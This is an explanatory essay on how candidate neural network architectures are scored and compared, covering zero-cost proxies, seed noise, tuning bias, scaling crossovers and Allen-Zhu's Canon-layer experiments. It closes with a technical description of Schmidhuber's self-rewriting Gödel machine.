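Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Build AI That Builds AI* describes GHN-2, a 2021 version by Boris Knyazev and colleagues, who trained it on a million random architectures made from 15 types of component. New architectures of a similar kind classified 66.9 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly on average with predicted weights, and 69.2 percent after 2,500 steps of ordinary training. On ImageNet, they classified 27.2 percent correctly with predicted weights, which took less than a second to predict, and 25.6 percent after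 5,000 steps of training.

The 66.9 percent accuracy achieved with predicted weights is far below the roughly 97 percent that fully trained networks in the DARTS space reach. The predicted weights resemble the result of a short training run, so they may rank designs no better than a short run would. Accuracy also fell to about 60 percent on architectures unlike the training examples. Designs with a new kind of operation are even harder to score because the hypernetwork has no component type for it, which seriously limits its use in finding architectures that people have missed.

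### Scores without training

The cheapest estimates examine a network before it has learned anything. A typical one, from Zhou and colleagues, works as follows:

1. It feeds 64 images of random noise through the untrained network.
2. For each layer, it measures how many independent directions the outputs vary in.
3. It compares the outputs with random labels and calculates how each weight would have to change.
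4. It checks whether those changes are spread over many weights or concentrated in a few, and adds up the results.
5. It multiplies the two measurements together, with a correction for depth.

The measure in step 2 is

(Σ λ<sub>i</sub>)² / Σ λ<sub>i</sub>²

where λ<sub>i</sub> is the amount of variation in direction *i*. Four directions with variation 1 each give 16/4 = 4. If the variations are 7, 1, 1 and 1, the result is 100/52, or about 1.9, because most of the variation lies along one direction. The idea is that a layer whose outputs nearly all lie along one line cannot pass on much information. That is sensible, but it concerns what the network could do and not what training will make it do.

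The standard baseline for all such scores is the number of parameters, which can be read directly off the design. On NAS-Bench-201 with CIFAR-10, Zhou and colleagues report a tau of 0.669 for their score and 0.623 for counting arithmetic operations, which means the two methods rank roughly 83 and 81 percent of pairs of designs correctly. Their score had a larger lead on a small version of ImageNet, with a tau of 0.675 against 0.545.

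Yang, Wang and colleagues compared 17 published scores and two simple counts on the same benchmark. They reran 15 of the scores and took the results for the other two from an earlier collection. They also report the accuracy of the networks each method picked from random samples of 3,000.

| Method | Tau, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy of its pick, % | Tau, small ImageNet | Accuracy of its pick, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
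| Number of parameters | 0.578 | 93.71 | 0.520 | 42.80 |
| GraSP | 0.312 | 89.10 | 0.330 | 28.21 |
| ZiCo | 0.588 | 93.71 | 0.596 | 42.80 |
| AZ-NAS, a combination of four scores | 0.741 | 93.60 | 0.695 | 44.90 |
| CoRA-NAS before any training | 0.786 | 93.52 | 0.760 | 44.24 |
| CoRA-NAS with the learning-curve correction | 0.793 | 94.24 | 0.802 | 46.28 |
| Best network available | 1 | 94.33 | 1 | 47.25 |

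A higher tau didn't always lead to a better choice. On CIFAR-10, the untrained version of CoRA-NAS ranked the whole collection far better than parameter count did, yet choosing by parameter count gave slightly better networks. Tau gives equal weight to every pair, including easy pairs in which one network performs very badly. NAS-Bench-201 has many such pairs because one of its five operations outputs only zeros. But a search has to rank the few best designs correctly, and the differences between those are the smallest.

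The networks picked by ZiCo, GradSign and SWAP had exactly the same average accuracy, and the same spread, as those picked by parameter count on all three datasets. These three scores use more complicated calculations, but they almost certainly chose the same networks as the parameter count did, which were the largest ones. Combining such scores adds little. *ZAPS* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.996 between the number of parameters and the number of operations on the same benchmark, so using both is almost the same as using one.

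Counting parameters works on these benchmarks because the networks differ in size and larger ones tend to be more accurate. It is useless for a comparison like Shazeer's, in which every candidate has the same number of weights. Architecture researchers want to know which design makes better use of a given size, and they can't learn that from a score that mostly measures size.

A score's correlation with accuracy can even change sign from one space to another. The jacov score, which compares how an untrained network responds to different images, had a tau of about 0.6 on NAS-Bench-201, according to Zhou and colleagues. On another collection, NAS-Bench-101, Yang, Wang and colleagues found that jacov tended to reverse the order given by the other scores, and that leaving it out improved the ranking. Someone exploring a new space wouldn't know in advance which scores to trust.

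Published values of tau also need to be read with some caution, because papers differ in which accuracy they compare the score with and how many networks they include. Zhou and colleagues report a tau of 0.102 for a score called Zen on NAS-Bench-201 with CIFAR-10, while Yang, Wang and colleagues report 0.296 on the same benchmark. Both groups were also introducing their own methods.

### Loss as an estimate of ability

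Even a fully trained language model's loss is a stand-in for how well it does what people want. Narang and colleagues found rank correlations (Spearman's rho) between their models' perplexity and task scores of 0.87 for a set of language-understanding tests, 0.80 for summarising and 0.69 for answering questions. These are high, but there were large exceptions. Transparent attention's final loss was only 2 percent above the standard Transformer's, yet it scored 54 on language understanding, compared with the standard version's 72.

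Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) found larger gaps in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, a study at the Chinese company Tencent. One modification replaces the usual attention formula with one that scores each earlier token separately. It raised the loss by 2.4 percent and lowered average accuracy on twelve tests by 16 percentage points. A search that ranked designs only by loss would have placed it close to the baseline. The mismatch between loss and accuracy mostly affected changes to attention, a focus of much architecture research.

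### How many runs a comparison needs

Training the same design twice with different random seeds gives different scores, because the seed changes the initial weights and often the order of the data. It may therefore take several runs of each design to show that one is better than another.

Let *s* be the standard deviation of the score across seeds and *d* the true difference between the designs. The average of *n* runs has a standard deviation of *s*/√*n*, and the difference between two such averages has one of *s*√(2/*n*). Researchers commonly accept a 5 percent risk of declaring a difference when there is none, which means that the measured difference has to exceed 1.96 of these standard deviations. They also commonly want an 80 percent chance of noticing a real difference, which requires a further 0.84. So

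*d* = (1.96 + 0.84) · *s*√(2/*n*)

and solving for *n* gives

*n* ≈ 15.7 *s*²/*d*²

If changing the random seed moves the score by 1 point and the true difference between two designs is 0.5 points, detecting that difference takes 63 runs of each design. Detecting a difference of 0.25 points takes four times as many, because the number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference.

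Zhao and colleagues trained their baseline, a model with 1.2 billion parameters, three times and found a standard deviation of 0.21 points in average accuracy. If that figure is accurate, detecting a gain of half a point takes about three runs of each design, and detecting a gain of 0.2 points takes 17. Each run took 16 hours on eight processors, so the 34 runs for the smaller gain would take over three weeks on the same hardware. Three runs are also too few to estimate the standard deviation precisely, since the usual 95 percent interval extends from about half the measured value to six times it.

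The study tested 19 modifications, most of them with a single run. Six beat the baseline by more than two standard deviations, six were worse by as much, and seven were in between. If none of the 19 had any effect, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5 percent level would be 62 percent, since 1 − 0.95<sup>19</sup> = 0.62. Zhao and colleagues therefore divided the 5 percent threshold by 19, and only two improvements passed: Softpick, which sets below-average attention weights to zero, and HybridNorm, which changes where the network rescales its numbers.

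Even this may be generous, because the calculation treats the standard deviation from three runs as exact. Softpick had three runs of its own, and in a test that allows for the uncertainty, the probability of such a result by chance is 0.0053. That would be strong evidence if only one design had been tested, but it is above the corrected threshold of 0.0026. HybridNorm had only one run at this size. The squared function that machine search found for Primer gained about half a point over a gated baseline, which was not significant after the correction.

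### Why the winner of a large search disappoints

A search compares many candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. That candidate is probably good, but luck probably raised its score too, and this effect grows with the number of candidates.

Suppose a search tries 1,000 candidates. Their true gains over the baseline follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and each measurement adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 point. The measured gains then have a standard deviation of √(0.3² + 1²) = 1.044 points. The largest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's measured gain will be about 3.24 × 1.044 = 3.4 points.

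Most of that is luck. The share of a measured gain that is real, on average, equals the share of the total variance that comes from true differences:

0.3² / (0.3² + 1²) = 0.09 / 1.09 ≈ 8 percent

The winner's true gain is therefore about 0.28 points. The best candidate in the pool has a true gain of about 3.24 × 0.3 = 0.97 points, but the search usually misses it.

Averaging nine runs of each candidate reduces the noise to a third of a point and raises the winner's real gain to about 0.65, but it takes nine times as much compute. A better plan is to run every candidate once, then do nine fresh runs for each of the top 50.

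| Procedure | Training runs | Winner's measured gain | Winner's real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run each | 1,000 | 3.4 | 0.28 |
| Nine runs each | 9,000 | 1.5 | 0.65 |
| One run each, then nine fresh runs for the top 50 | 1,450 | 1.2 | 0.60 |
| No noise at all | – | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The two-stage plan gets over 90 percent of the benefit of running every design nine times, with about a sixth of the computing. The second stage should ignore the first scores, because the 50 designs were picked for those scores, which therefore tend to overstate how good the designs are. The same bias affects any paper that reports the best design from a search using the score that selected it.

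If true gains and errors both follow bell curves, one noisy run per candidate in this example corresponds to a tau of about 0.18, close to the 0.195 that Yu and colleagues measured for weight sharing in their largest image space. Picking the top of such a ranking would capture about 30 percent of the gain that a perfect ranking would give.

Averaging over seeds removes random noise but not systematic error. A score based on parameter count, for example, is the same every time, so repeating the count doesn't make the score more accurate. A better search method can make systematic errors more harmful, because it is better at finding designs whose scores are too high. The quick memory test that gave Context-First DeltaNet too high a score may be an example of systematic error. More runs of the same test would have confirmed the high score.

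### Unequal tuning

The results of a training run depend on settings such as the learning rate and the number of examples per step. Someone who invents a new design naturally tries several settings until it works well. If the old design is run only with the settings from an earlier paper, the comparison measures the extra tuning as well as the design. This is a form of the selection effect, since the best of several attempts with the new design is compared with a single attempt with the old one.

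Research on optimizers shows how large the error can be. AdamW has been the standard optimizer for language models for years, and many papers claimed that a replacement trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen and colleagues found that several of these papers used the same AdamW recipe, whose learning rate was far too low for a small model. Correcting the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast.

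They then tuned AdamW and ten rivals with equal care. For each optimizer, they changed one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and stopped when no change did. They repeated this for several model sizes and amounts of data. To measure a rival's speed-up, they fitted a power law to AdamW's results and used it to estimate how much data AdamW would need to match the rival's loss. If the rival reached some loss after 10 billion tokens and AdamW would need 13 billion, the speed-up was 1.3.

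No competing optimizer was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The speedup was greatest in the smallest models and fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, the competing optimizers also no longer did better on question-answering and reasoning tests. With the largest amount of data, AdamW averaged 67.15 percent and Muon 66.98 percent. So most of the claimed advantage came from comparison with a poorly tuned AdamW, though a small real improvement in loss remained.

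Giving both sides identical settings is also unfair. The best value of weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training, was about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for an optimizer called Lion, so any shared value would put one of them at a disadvantage. Careful studies can still disagree. Semenov and colleagues tested many of the same optimizers in 2025 and found that Mars beat Muon. Wen and colleagues found the opposite, and attributed most of the disagreement to the other group's smaller batches of data and some of it to less thorough tuning.

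Narang and colleagues used the same settings for nearly all the Transformer versions they compared, and most versions brought no meaningful improvement. Those that helped were mostly small changes, designs that had more parameters or ran more slowly, or designs first developed in the same code the researchers were using. The Evolved Transformer, which an evolutionary search produced, ended with a loss of 1.863, slightly worse than the standard Transformer's 1.838.

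One objection is that fixed settings favour the standard Transformer, because people had spent years finding settings that suit it. Narang and colleagues replied that a useful improvement shouldn't depend on delicate tuning, and that if tuning were the whole explanation, more of the new designs should have happened to suit the settings they got. They also tried 25 other configurations of one design, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Its early loss was originally 2.40, and only two of the new configurations improved on that. The better one reached 2.265, still well behind the standard Transformer's 2.182.

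One design does not settle the matter, and the optimizer study weakens the first part of their reply, because the best optimizers there did need their own settings. Fixed settings work well for finding changes that anyone can drop into an existing model, but poorly for finding a design that would be better after years of its own tuning. A very unfamiliar architecture is likely to be such a design. Zhao and colleagues also used fixed settings, and acknowledge that this puts some methods at a disadvantage.

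Tuning a design fairly takes many training runs. If a design has eight settings and each has four plausible values, changing them one at a time takes about 25 runs for a single pass. Running each with three seeds brings the total to 75, for one candidate at one size. Automated searches mostly skip this tuning and train every candidate with much the same recipe, which biases them towards designs that resemble the one the recipe was made for.

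## Why results at small scale may not hold at full scale

Of two designs, the one that is better at small scale may be worse at full scale, because the other's loss may fall faster as the models and their training data grow. Repeated runs and careful tuning cannot rule this out, because they can only show which design is better at the size tested.

### Two curves that cross

Researchers often describe this with a power law for the excess loss, the part of the loss above the lowest level that any amount of training could reach. Let C be the training compute in multiples of the budget for one test, and suppose that the excess losses of two designs are

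A: 1.00 · C<sup>−0.05</sup>

B: 1.05 · C<sup>−0.06</sup>

B starts out worse but improves slightly faster.

| Compute, C | Excess loss of A | Excess loss of B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.050 | A, by 5% |
| 10 | 0.891 | 0.915 | A, by 2.6% |
| 100 | 0.794 | 0.797 | A, by 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.708 | 0.694 | B, by 2.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.631 | 0.604 | B, by 4.2% |

Dividing B's formula by A's gives 1.05 · C<sup>−0.01</sup>, which equals 1 when C = 1.05<sup>100</sup>, or about 131. The design that wins a test at C = 1 is therefore the worse choice above about 131 times that budget.

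Real projects make much larger jumps in scale. Published research usually compares designs by training models with about 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Inkling, an open model from Thinking Machines Lab, uses 41 billion of its 975 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 45 trillion tokens, according to *Inkling* (Willison, 2026). Multiplying the parameters used per token by the number of training tokens gives about 14,000 times as much compute for Inkling as for the smaller models.

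A second test at a tenth of the budget would show a trend in B's favour, but it would not reliably predict the crossing. A would lead by 7.4 percent there and by 5 percent at the full budget, so a tenfold change in compute shifts the ratio by only 2.3 percent. Estimating that shift requires four measured losses, and if each is off by 1 percent, the error in the shift is about √4 × 1 = 2 percent. A 1 percent error in a loss, about 0.01 here, is ordinary. Repeated runs differed by about 0.005 in Shazeer's experiment and by about 0.014 for one of the designs that Narang and colleagues tested. Even if the 5 percent lead were exact, the researcher could place the crossing anywhere from 14 to more than 10<sup>16</sup> times the full budget.

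Over a thousandfold range of compute, the ratio would shift by nearly 7 percent, which is easier to measure, but the smallest models might be too small to follow the same curve. Bhatti (2025), in *Architectural Trade-offs in Small Language Models Under Compute Constraints*, compared two ways of encoding each token's position, using networks of about 0.4 million parameters. The loss was 2.010 with RoPE, which is common in large models, and 1.974 with an older method. Bhatti concludes that techniques from large models may not help small ones. But elsewhere the paper reports a loss of about 2.01 for what appears to be the same network with the older method, so the difference may be noise.

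### Gains that depend on scale

In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Yi Tay and colleagues at Google trained ten architectures, including the standard Transformer, the Switch Transformer and several that replace ordinary attention, at a range of sizes. The best architecture changed with scale. The standard Transformer did not always have the lowest loss for a given amount of compute, but it improved the most as compute grew, so a search at small scale might have rejected it.

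Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found the same effect in the history of the field. By an earlier estimate, better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested important innovations from that period in small models and found that these accounted for less than a factor of 10. Other innovations, taken from the literature, added less than another factor of 10.

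The researchers found most of the missing gain when they compared the Transformer with its predecessor, a recurrent network called the LSTM, at several sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with compute. By extrapolating this trend to the scale of recent models, they could account for a total gain of 6,930 times, most of it from the change of architecture. That figure depends on the extrapolation, but they measured the growing advantage in their own experiments.

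They also found that many of the other innovations helped by about the same factor at every scale. Small tests may therefore be fairly reliable for modest changes to an existing design, but much less reliable for a replacement as different as the Transformer was from the LSTM. Designs that people have missed are more likely to be very different from existing ones, so small tests may be less useful for finding them.

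Gains can shrink with scale too, as the advantage of new optimizers over AdamW did in the study by Wen and colleagues.

### Noise at academic scale and five artificial tasks

Random variation in a small test can also hide a difference that a larger test would reveal. In Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, a series of controlled experiments, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained academic-scale models several times with different random seeds. Scores commonly varied by 2 to 4 percentage points. The variation reached 4 points on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, 3 on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, and 8 and 9 on two tests that require the model to extract facts from documents. Changing only the initial weights, with the training data in the same order, produced equally large variation.

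Allen-Zhu, then a researcher at Meta, therefore made up five tasks and trained networks of under 100 million parameters on each from scratch.

| Task | What the network has to do |
|---|---|
| Depo | Read links in shuffled order, such as B→D, A→B, D→C and C→A, and name the item that comes *k* links after a given one |
| Brevo | Read a list of dependencies and write out everything that one item depends on, in a valid order |
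| Capo | Memorise invented biographies after seeing each person 100 times |
| Mano | Work out expressions such as (5 × 6) + (3 − 9) and give the remainder after dividing by 23 |
| Lano | Write long sequences that obey an invented grammar |

In the Depo example, the item two links after A is D. The answer to the Mano example is 1. The network has to answer both questions without writing down intermediate steps. On such tasks, one design may score 90 percent and another 5 percent, a difference far larger than the noise.

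These experiments led Allen-Zhu to a component called a Canon layer. Suppose a text mentions "Mary Smith" and later repeats "Mary", and the network should predict "Smith". The network's record of the first "Mary" cannot contain "Smith", because each token draws only on the tokens before it. A Transformer therefore normally uses two attention layers. One copies "Mary" into the record of "Smith", and a later one searches for a record that contains "Mary". Attention compares a token with all the preceding text, which is far more computation than copying from one word to the next requires.

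A Canon layer does the copying directly:

h′<sub>t</sub> = h<sub>t</sub> + w<sub>0</sub> ⊙ h<sub>t</sub> + w<sub>1</sub> ⊙ h<sub>t−1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> ⊙ h<sub>t−2</sub> + w<sub>3</sub> ⊙ h<sub>t−3</sub>

Here h<sub>t</sub> is the list of numbers for token *t*, the w's are lists of weights that training adjusts, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. So each token receives a weighted mixture of itself and the three tokens before it. The name comes from the musical canon, in which the same melody enters again after a delay. Allen-Zhu inserts the layer at up to four places in each block of the network: before attention, inside attention, before the feed-forward part, and inside the feed-forward part.

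Canon layers had a large effect on the artificial tasks. A Transformer trained on chains of up to eight links scored close to zero on four-link questions. After Canon layers were added, increasing its parameters by about half a percent, it answered more than half of the eight-link questions correctly.

At academic scale, with ordinary text, the improvement from Canon layers almost disappeared. They clearly helped some weak designs, such as a linear attention model with no short-range mixing of its own, but for the standard Transformer the gain was smaller than the difference between random seeds. A researcher who relied on that experiment would have had no reason to keep Canon layers.

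### The larger comparison

Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) repeated the comparison with 64 models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, trained on 1 to 2 trillion tokens. The results were public by December 2025, and the paper followed in November 2026. Allen-Zhu trained each configuration with two or three learning rates, chosen after a wider search, so the older designs received as much tuning as the new ones.

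The table shows the average score on 13 standard tests and the score on one of them, MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Each score is the better of the results from two learning rates.

| Parameters and tokens | 13 tests, plain Transformer | 13 tests, with Canon layers | MMLU, plain | MMLU, with Canon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion, 1 trillion | 57.7 | 58.9 | 44.5 | 47.0 |
| 1.3 billion, 2 trillion | 57.7 | 58.7 | 45.5 | 46.8 |
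| 3 billion, 1 trillion | 62.3 | 63.8 | 53.2 | 56.1 |
| 8 billion, 1 trillion | 66.9 | 67.7 | 60.6 | 62.4 |

In all four settings, the worse of the two Canon runs had a higher average than the better plain run. Canon layers also did better in all eight comparisons at equal learning rates. If they made no difference and the comparisons were independent, the probability of this result would be 1 in 256. The comparisons are not entirely independent, because models of the same size share a seed and data order, and Allen-Zhu did not repeat any run with another seed.

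The gain at 8 billion parameters is only 0.8 points, but it corresponds to a considerable reduction in training. The model with Canon layers reached the plain model's final MMLU score after about 720 billion of the trillion tokens, or 28 percent fewer, which the paper rounds to 30. The reduction was 32 percent at 3 billion parameters and 25 or 37 percent at 1.3 billion, depending on the amount of data. With a target score one point higher or lower, the estimate for the largest model ranges from 26.5 to 33.9 percent. The first version of the code made each training step about 13 percent slower, so the reduction in training time was nearer 20 percent. Faster code later cut the slowdown to 2 or 3 percent.

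Two other things changed along with the number of tokens. The Canon models apply RoPE to only a quarter of the numbers it normally covers, so the gains come from the whole recipe, not just the extra layers. The training text was also better than in the academic-scale runs. Allen-Zhu acknowledges that either more tokens or better text could have made the difference visible.

Noise may be only part of the reason the gain did not show up at academic scale. Zhao and colleagues' test averages varied by only about 0.2 points between seeds at a similar size. If Allen-Zhu's averages were that stable, a gain of a full point would have been visible in single runs. In that case, the benefit itself was probably smaller after 100 billion tokens than after a trillion.

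The other 48 runs compared three families of linear attention. Allen-Zhu first improved two of them, GLA and Gated DeltaNet, by shrinking their output gate, which rescales a layer's results. The full gate took up a third of the layer's parameters. Replacing the gate's large table of weights with the product of two thin ones cut the gate from 1.07 billion to 6.55 million parameters in the largest model and freed the rest for other parts of the layer.

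The paper calls its improved Gated DeltaNet "GDN2". Liu and colleagues use the same abbreviation for Gated DeltaNet-2, the model from which the search for Context-First DeltaNet started. These are separate models, with different authors and different changes.

GLA only adds to its memory and lacks Gated DeltaNet's correction step. The table shows the average over the 13 tests for Allen-Zhu's versions.

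| Parameters | GLA | Gated DeltaNet | GLA with Canon | Gated DeltaNet with Canon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 56.9 | 58.0 | 59.7 | 59.4 |
| 3 billion | 63.0 | 63.7 | 64.2 | 64.2 |
| 8 billion | 67.6 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 68.2 |

Gated DeltaNet leads at every size, but its lead almost vanishes when both models get Canon layers. Allen-Zhu suggests that its correction step mostly helps the network use neighbouring tokens, which Canon layers do more simply. Gated DeltaNet still leads by one point on MMLU at 8 billion parameters, so the correction may do something more. The result raises a problem for much of the human research on linear attention, and for the agents that build on it, because better access to the last few words can look like better memory.

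### What good benchmark scores can hide

At every size, both of these linear attention models with Canon layers had a higher average score across the 13 tests than the Transformer with Canon layers. But those tests mostly measure knowledge and common sense stored in a model's weights. Allen-Zhu also tested whether the models could use information in the text they were given.

In one test, a model receives the birth years of five people, scattered through unrelated Wikipedia text, and must then give one of the years. Without the Wikipedia text, all the models scored at least 99.1 percent. With 500 tokens of it, the Transformers scored at least 99.5 percent, while the linear models fell to between 94.9 and 98.2 percent at 8 billion parameters and as low as 72.5 percent at 1.3 billion. With 2,000 tokens, the best linear model of the largest size scored 68.2 percent, while both Transformers stayed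 above 97 percent.

The memory was large enough, since each layer of the largest linear models holds about a million numbers, and five names and years need only a tiny part of that. The models had not learned to store or retrieve the facts reliably, though longer training or different data might fix this.

A popular retrieval test did not reveal this weakness. It hides a sentence about a "special magic number" in a long text, and every model scored at least 99.4 percent with 500 tokens. Such a sentence stands out, whereas a birth year looks like the rest of an encyclopedia article. The search for Context-First DeltaNet used tests of this kind for its retrieval score, so it could have favoured designs that are better at retrieving odd sentences than ordinary ones. However, Liu and colleagues also tested the final model on more natural documents, where it kept a small lead.

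In another test, the model reads the birth years of three people, then reads that each of three others was born in the same year as one of them, and must give the birth year of one of those others. The problem is seven short sentences long. Nearly every model was right about a third of the time, which is no better than guessing among the three years. Only the 8-billion-parameter Transformers did better, at about 50 percent, and they lost most of that advantage when Allen-Zhu added 500 tokens of other text.

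These models had not been trained to follow instructions or to reason, and they had to answer immediately. Commercial systems can write out the intermediate step, so the result doesn't mean that they fail such questions. But we can learn almost nothing about which architecture would be better at combining two facts by comparing newly trained models, even at this size, because they all score too close to chance.

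Benchmarks on short texts have a similar limitation. Allen-Zhu cites a 2026 study in which Amanda Bertsch and colleagues tested 26 Transformer variants with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models' scores on short texts did not predict how well they worked after being adapted to long texts.

### The cost of a full test

Each of Allen-Zhu's largest runs took a little over three days on 512 processors, or about 40,000 hours of processor time, and cost roughly $100,000. Training 1,000 candidates once at this size would cost $100 million and take nearly nine years on the same processors. Testing each candidate at a second learning rate would double both the cost and the time. For comparison, ASI-Arch, one of the agent systems, ran 1,773 experiments.

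Training an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens is still well below full scale. For Inkling, the product of parameters per token and training tokens is about 230 times as large. At the same price per unit of compute, one run at that scale would cost around $23 million, and 1,000 runs would cost $23 billion. The real price depends on the hardware and how efficiently it runs, but these wouldn't change the price enough to make 1,000 runs sensible.

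Testing many designs in small models and only the best in large ones saves compute, and it works for designs that keep their advantage at larger scale. But design B in the earlier example would fail the small test and never be tested in a large model, and a better search method would not prevent this.

Context-First DeltaNet has passed only the lower stages of testing. Liu and colleagues' largest models had 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on about 87 billion tokens, slightly less text than Allen-Zhu used in the academic-scale runs where most differences between designs disappeared. Much of the design's lead on common-sense questions also came from BoolQ, the test on which scores changed by up to 3 points when Allen-Zhu changed the random seed.

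The design's lead in perplexity over Gated DeltaNet-2 was smaller in the larger models, but results at two sizes are weak evidence of what would happen at full scale. On WikiText, a collection of encyclopedia articles, the difference in loss fell from 0.032 to 0.020 as compute grew about 50-fold. If it kept falling by the same amount with each tenfold increase, it would reach zero at roughly 500 times the compute of the larger run. On LAMBADA, the difference fell from 0.045 to 0.016, and the same calculation gives a factor of nine. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens would use about 70 times the compute of the larger run, so by this rough calculation the design would still lead on WikiText but not on LAMBADA. With only one run at each size, noise could change either forecast.

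### Short convolutions, from Primer to Inkling

Some small-scale discoveries do hold at larger scale. A Canon layer is a short convolution, closely related to the one that Primer's search added to attention in 2021. Allen-Zhu learned of Primer only after releasing the first version of Part 4.1. People also arrived at similar components by other routes. A 2022 design called H3 included a short convolution, and the linear models Mamba, GLA and Gated DeltaNet adopted it.

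Primer's convolution and those of the linear models are inside attention or its replacement. Allen-Zhu found that adding convolution layers elsewhere in the block also helped, so Primer's search had found a useful operation but not all the places where it could be used. Training was also faster and more stable when each layer added its mixture to the original numbers instead of replacing them. Even layers with fixed random weights gave large gains on the artificial tasks.

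Five years after Primer, short convolutions appeared in very large open models. Inkling, one of these models, has them in every block, a detail that Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language model design, says he has seen less often. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* describes the operation as one that reads the current token and a fixed number of preceding ones, as a Canon layer does. According to Allen-Zhu, another large open model from 2026, Marin 535B-A23B, also uses short convolutions, and both models apply them inside attention and to the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts.

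Their use at this size suggests that the idea works far beyond the scale at which Primer's search found it. Measuring how much the convolutions contribute would require a second model of the same size without them. Not every new design needs a separate convolution. *Mamba-3 Part 1* explains that the developers of Mamba-3, a recent linear model, removed the convolution because the new rule for updating the memory already mixes neighbouring tokens, although the rule and the convolution are not exactly interchangeable.

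### Artificial tasks as a substitute for large runs

Artificial tasks might help if full tests take too much processor time and academic-scale tests are too noisy. Allen-Zhu reports that one training run on such a task takes 10 to 128 hours of processor time, between 100 and 1,000 times less than a run in the larger comparison. But a careful comparison needs many runs. For Depo, he used three levels of difficulty, four network sizes and four learning rates, which makes 48 runs per design, or roughly 500 to 6,000 hours. Testing one design this thoroughly on every task could take a substantial fraction of the 40,000 hours for an 8-billion-parameter model.

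The tasks predicted several results of the larger comparison. Canon layers improved Transformers. Among linear models, they helped GLA most, Gated DeltaNet less and Mamba2 least. GLA with Canon layers caught up with Gated DeltaNet. The linear models were also poor at retrieval, as they had been in the small networks. Academic-scale training on ordinary text had revealed the retrieval problem but hardly any of the other results.

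The size of the effects did not carry over to large models. Canon layers let models follow chains of reasoning two to four times as long on the artificial tasks, but raised the average score of large Transformers by only about one point. The small experiments had also suggested that adding Canon layers never does harm, but Mamba2 with 1.3 billion parameters lost 2 to 3 points on MMLU over the second half of its training. On Depo, small Transformers learned to follow several links much faster than linear models did, but nobody can yet check whether this holds for the large models, because nearly all of them fail to follow two links.

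These are more clearly advance predictions for Transformers than for Gated DeltaNet. The first version of Part 4.1 dates from May 2025, and Allen-Zhu released the large Transformers that July. He added the artificial tests of Gated DeltaNet only after a conference had accepted the paper, and the current version already refers to the large runs.

The same person, Allen-Zhu, also chose the tasks, invented the layers, ran the experiments and judged the outcome. He published his criteria for the tasks, which makes them easier to criticise. Each task had to require several steps of processing, which ruled out simple copying and recall, and the network had to reason without writing anything down. He also avoided testing skills better left to a calculator, and texts longer than those in training, because results on longer texts vary with the random seed.

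Each criterion has a drawback. Current systems solve hard problems largely by writing out their reasoning, and an architecture that is good at this might show no advantage on tasks that forbid it. Designs for very long texts are at a disadvantage for the same reason. More generally, a task can reveal an advantage only in a skill somebody thought to test. Canon layers did well partly because several of the tasks depend on combining information from neighbouring tokens.

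Allen-Zhu's tasks may miss the benefit of Primer's other main change, the squaring in the feed-forward part. Primer's developers found that squaring contributed more than the convolution when they trained on ordinary text. On Allen-Zhu's tasks, squaring had a negligible effect compared with Canon layers, and it did harm in gated networks. Either the tasks don't measure what squaring improves, or Primer's convolution was a weak version of a better idea, or both.

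An automated search that scored thousands of designs on these tasks would be more likely than Allen-Zhu's comparison to select designs that exploit the tasks' peculiarities, just as it selects lucky runs. He compared a modest number of designs, most of which other people had developed for ordinary text. In a small example he reports, a method of setting a network's initial weights that others had designed to improve recall and performance on longer texts made no measurable improvement on his tasks and often lowered the scores.

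*Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (Poli, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) offers independent support for the general approach. It reported that a different set of small tasks, including recall, predicted how the loss of language models would change with scale. Allen-Zhu also considers artificial tasks informative, but thinks recall is too shallow to tell architectures apart.

Almost all the evidence linking Allen-Zhu's five tasks to large models still comes from his own experiments. He has released the code, the results and the 16 Transformers, so others can repeat the retrieval and two-step tests on those models at little expense. He could not release the 48 linear models. Checking the claim that GLA catches up with Gated DeltaNet at 8 billion parameters would require training at least four new models, at about $100,000 each.

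## Systems that modify themselves: accepting a change by proof or by trial

Anyone who could prove that a new design was better would not need to train it to test it. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical system based on this idea. A Gödel machine rewrites its own program, unlike research agents such as the team behind Context-First DeltaNet, which design other networks. It makes a change only after proving that the change is worth making.

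### The Gödel machine

The machine's initial program has two parts. One acts in the world and can be any ordinary learning method, and the other searches for proofs. The program also contains axioms, which are statements that a proof may take for granted. They describe the hardware, the machine's own code, whatever is known about its surroundings, and the utility that the machine should maximise. A typical utility is

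u = E[ r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T) ]

where r(t) is the reward at time t, T is the end of the machine's life and E stands for the expected value. The machine then works as follows:

1. The proof searcher runs many short programs. Each one can write a replacement for the machine's code and build up a proof about it, line by line.
2. A checking routine compares the last line of the proof with a fixed statement: switching to the replacement at time t gives a higher utility than carrying on with the present code.
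3. If the line doesn't match, the search continues.
4. If it matches and there is still time before t, the machine runs the replacement, which may rewrite everything, including the proof searcher.

The short programs can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference, or recording something read from the machine's own memory, so they cannot make an invalid step.

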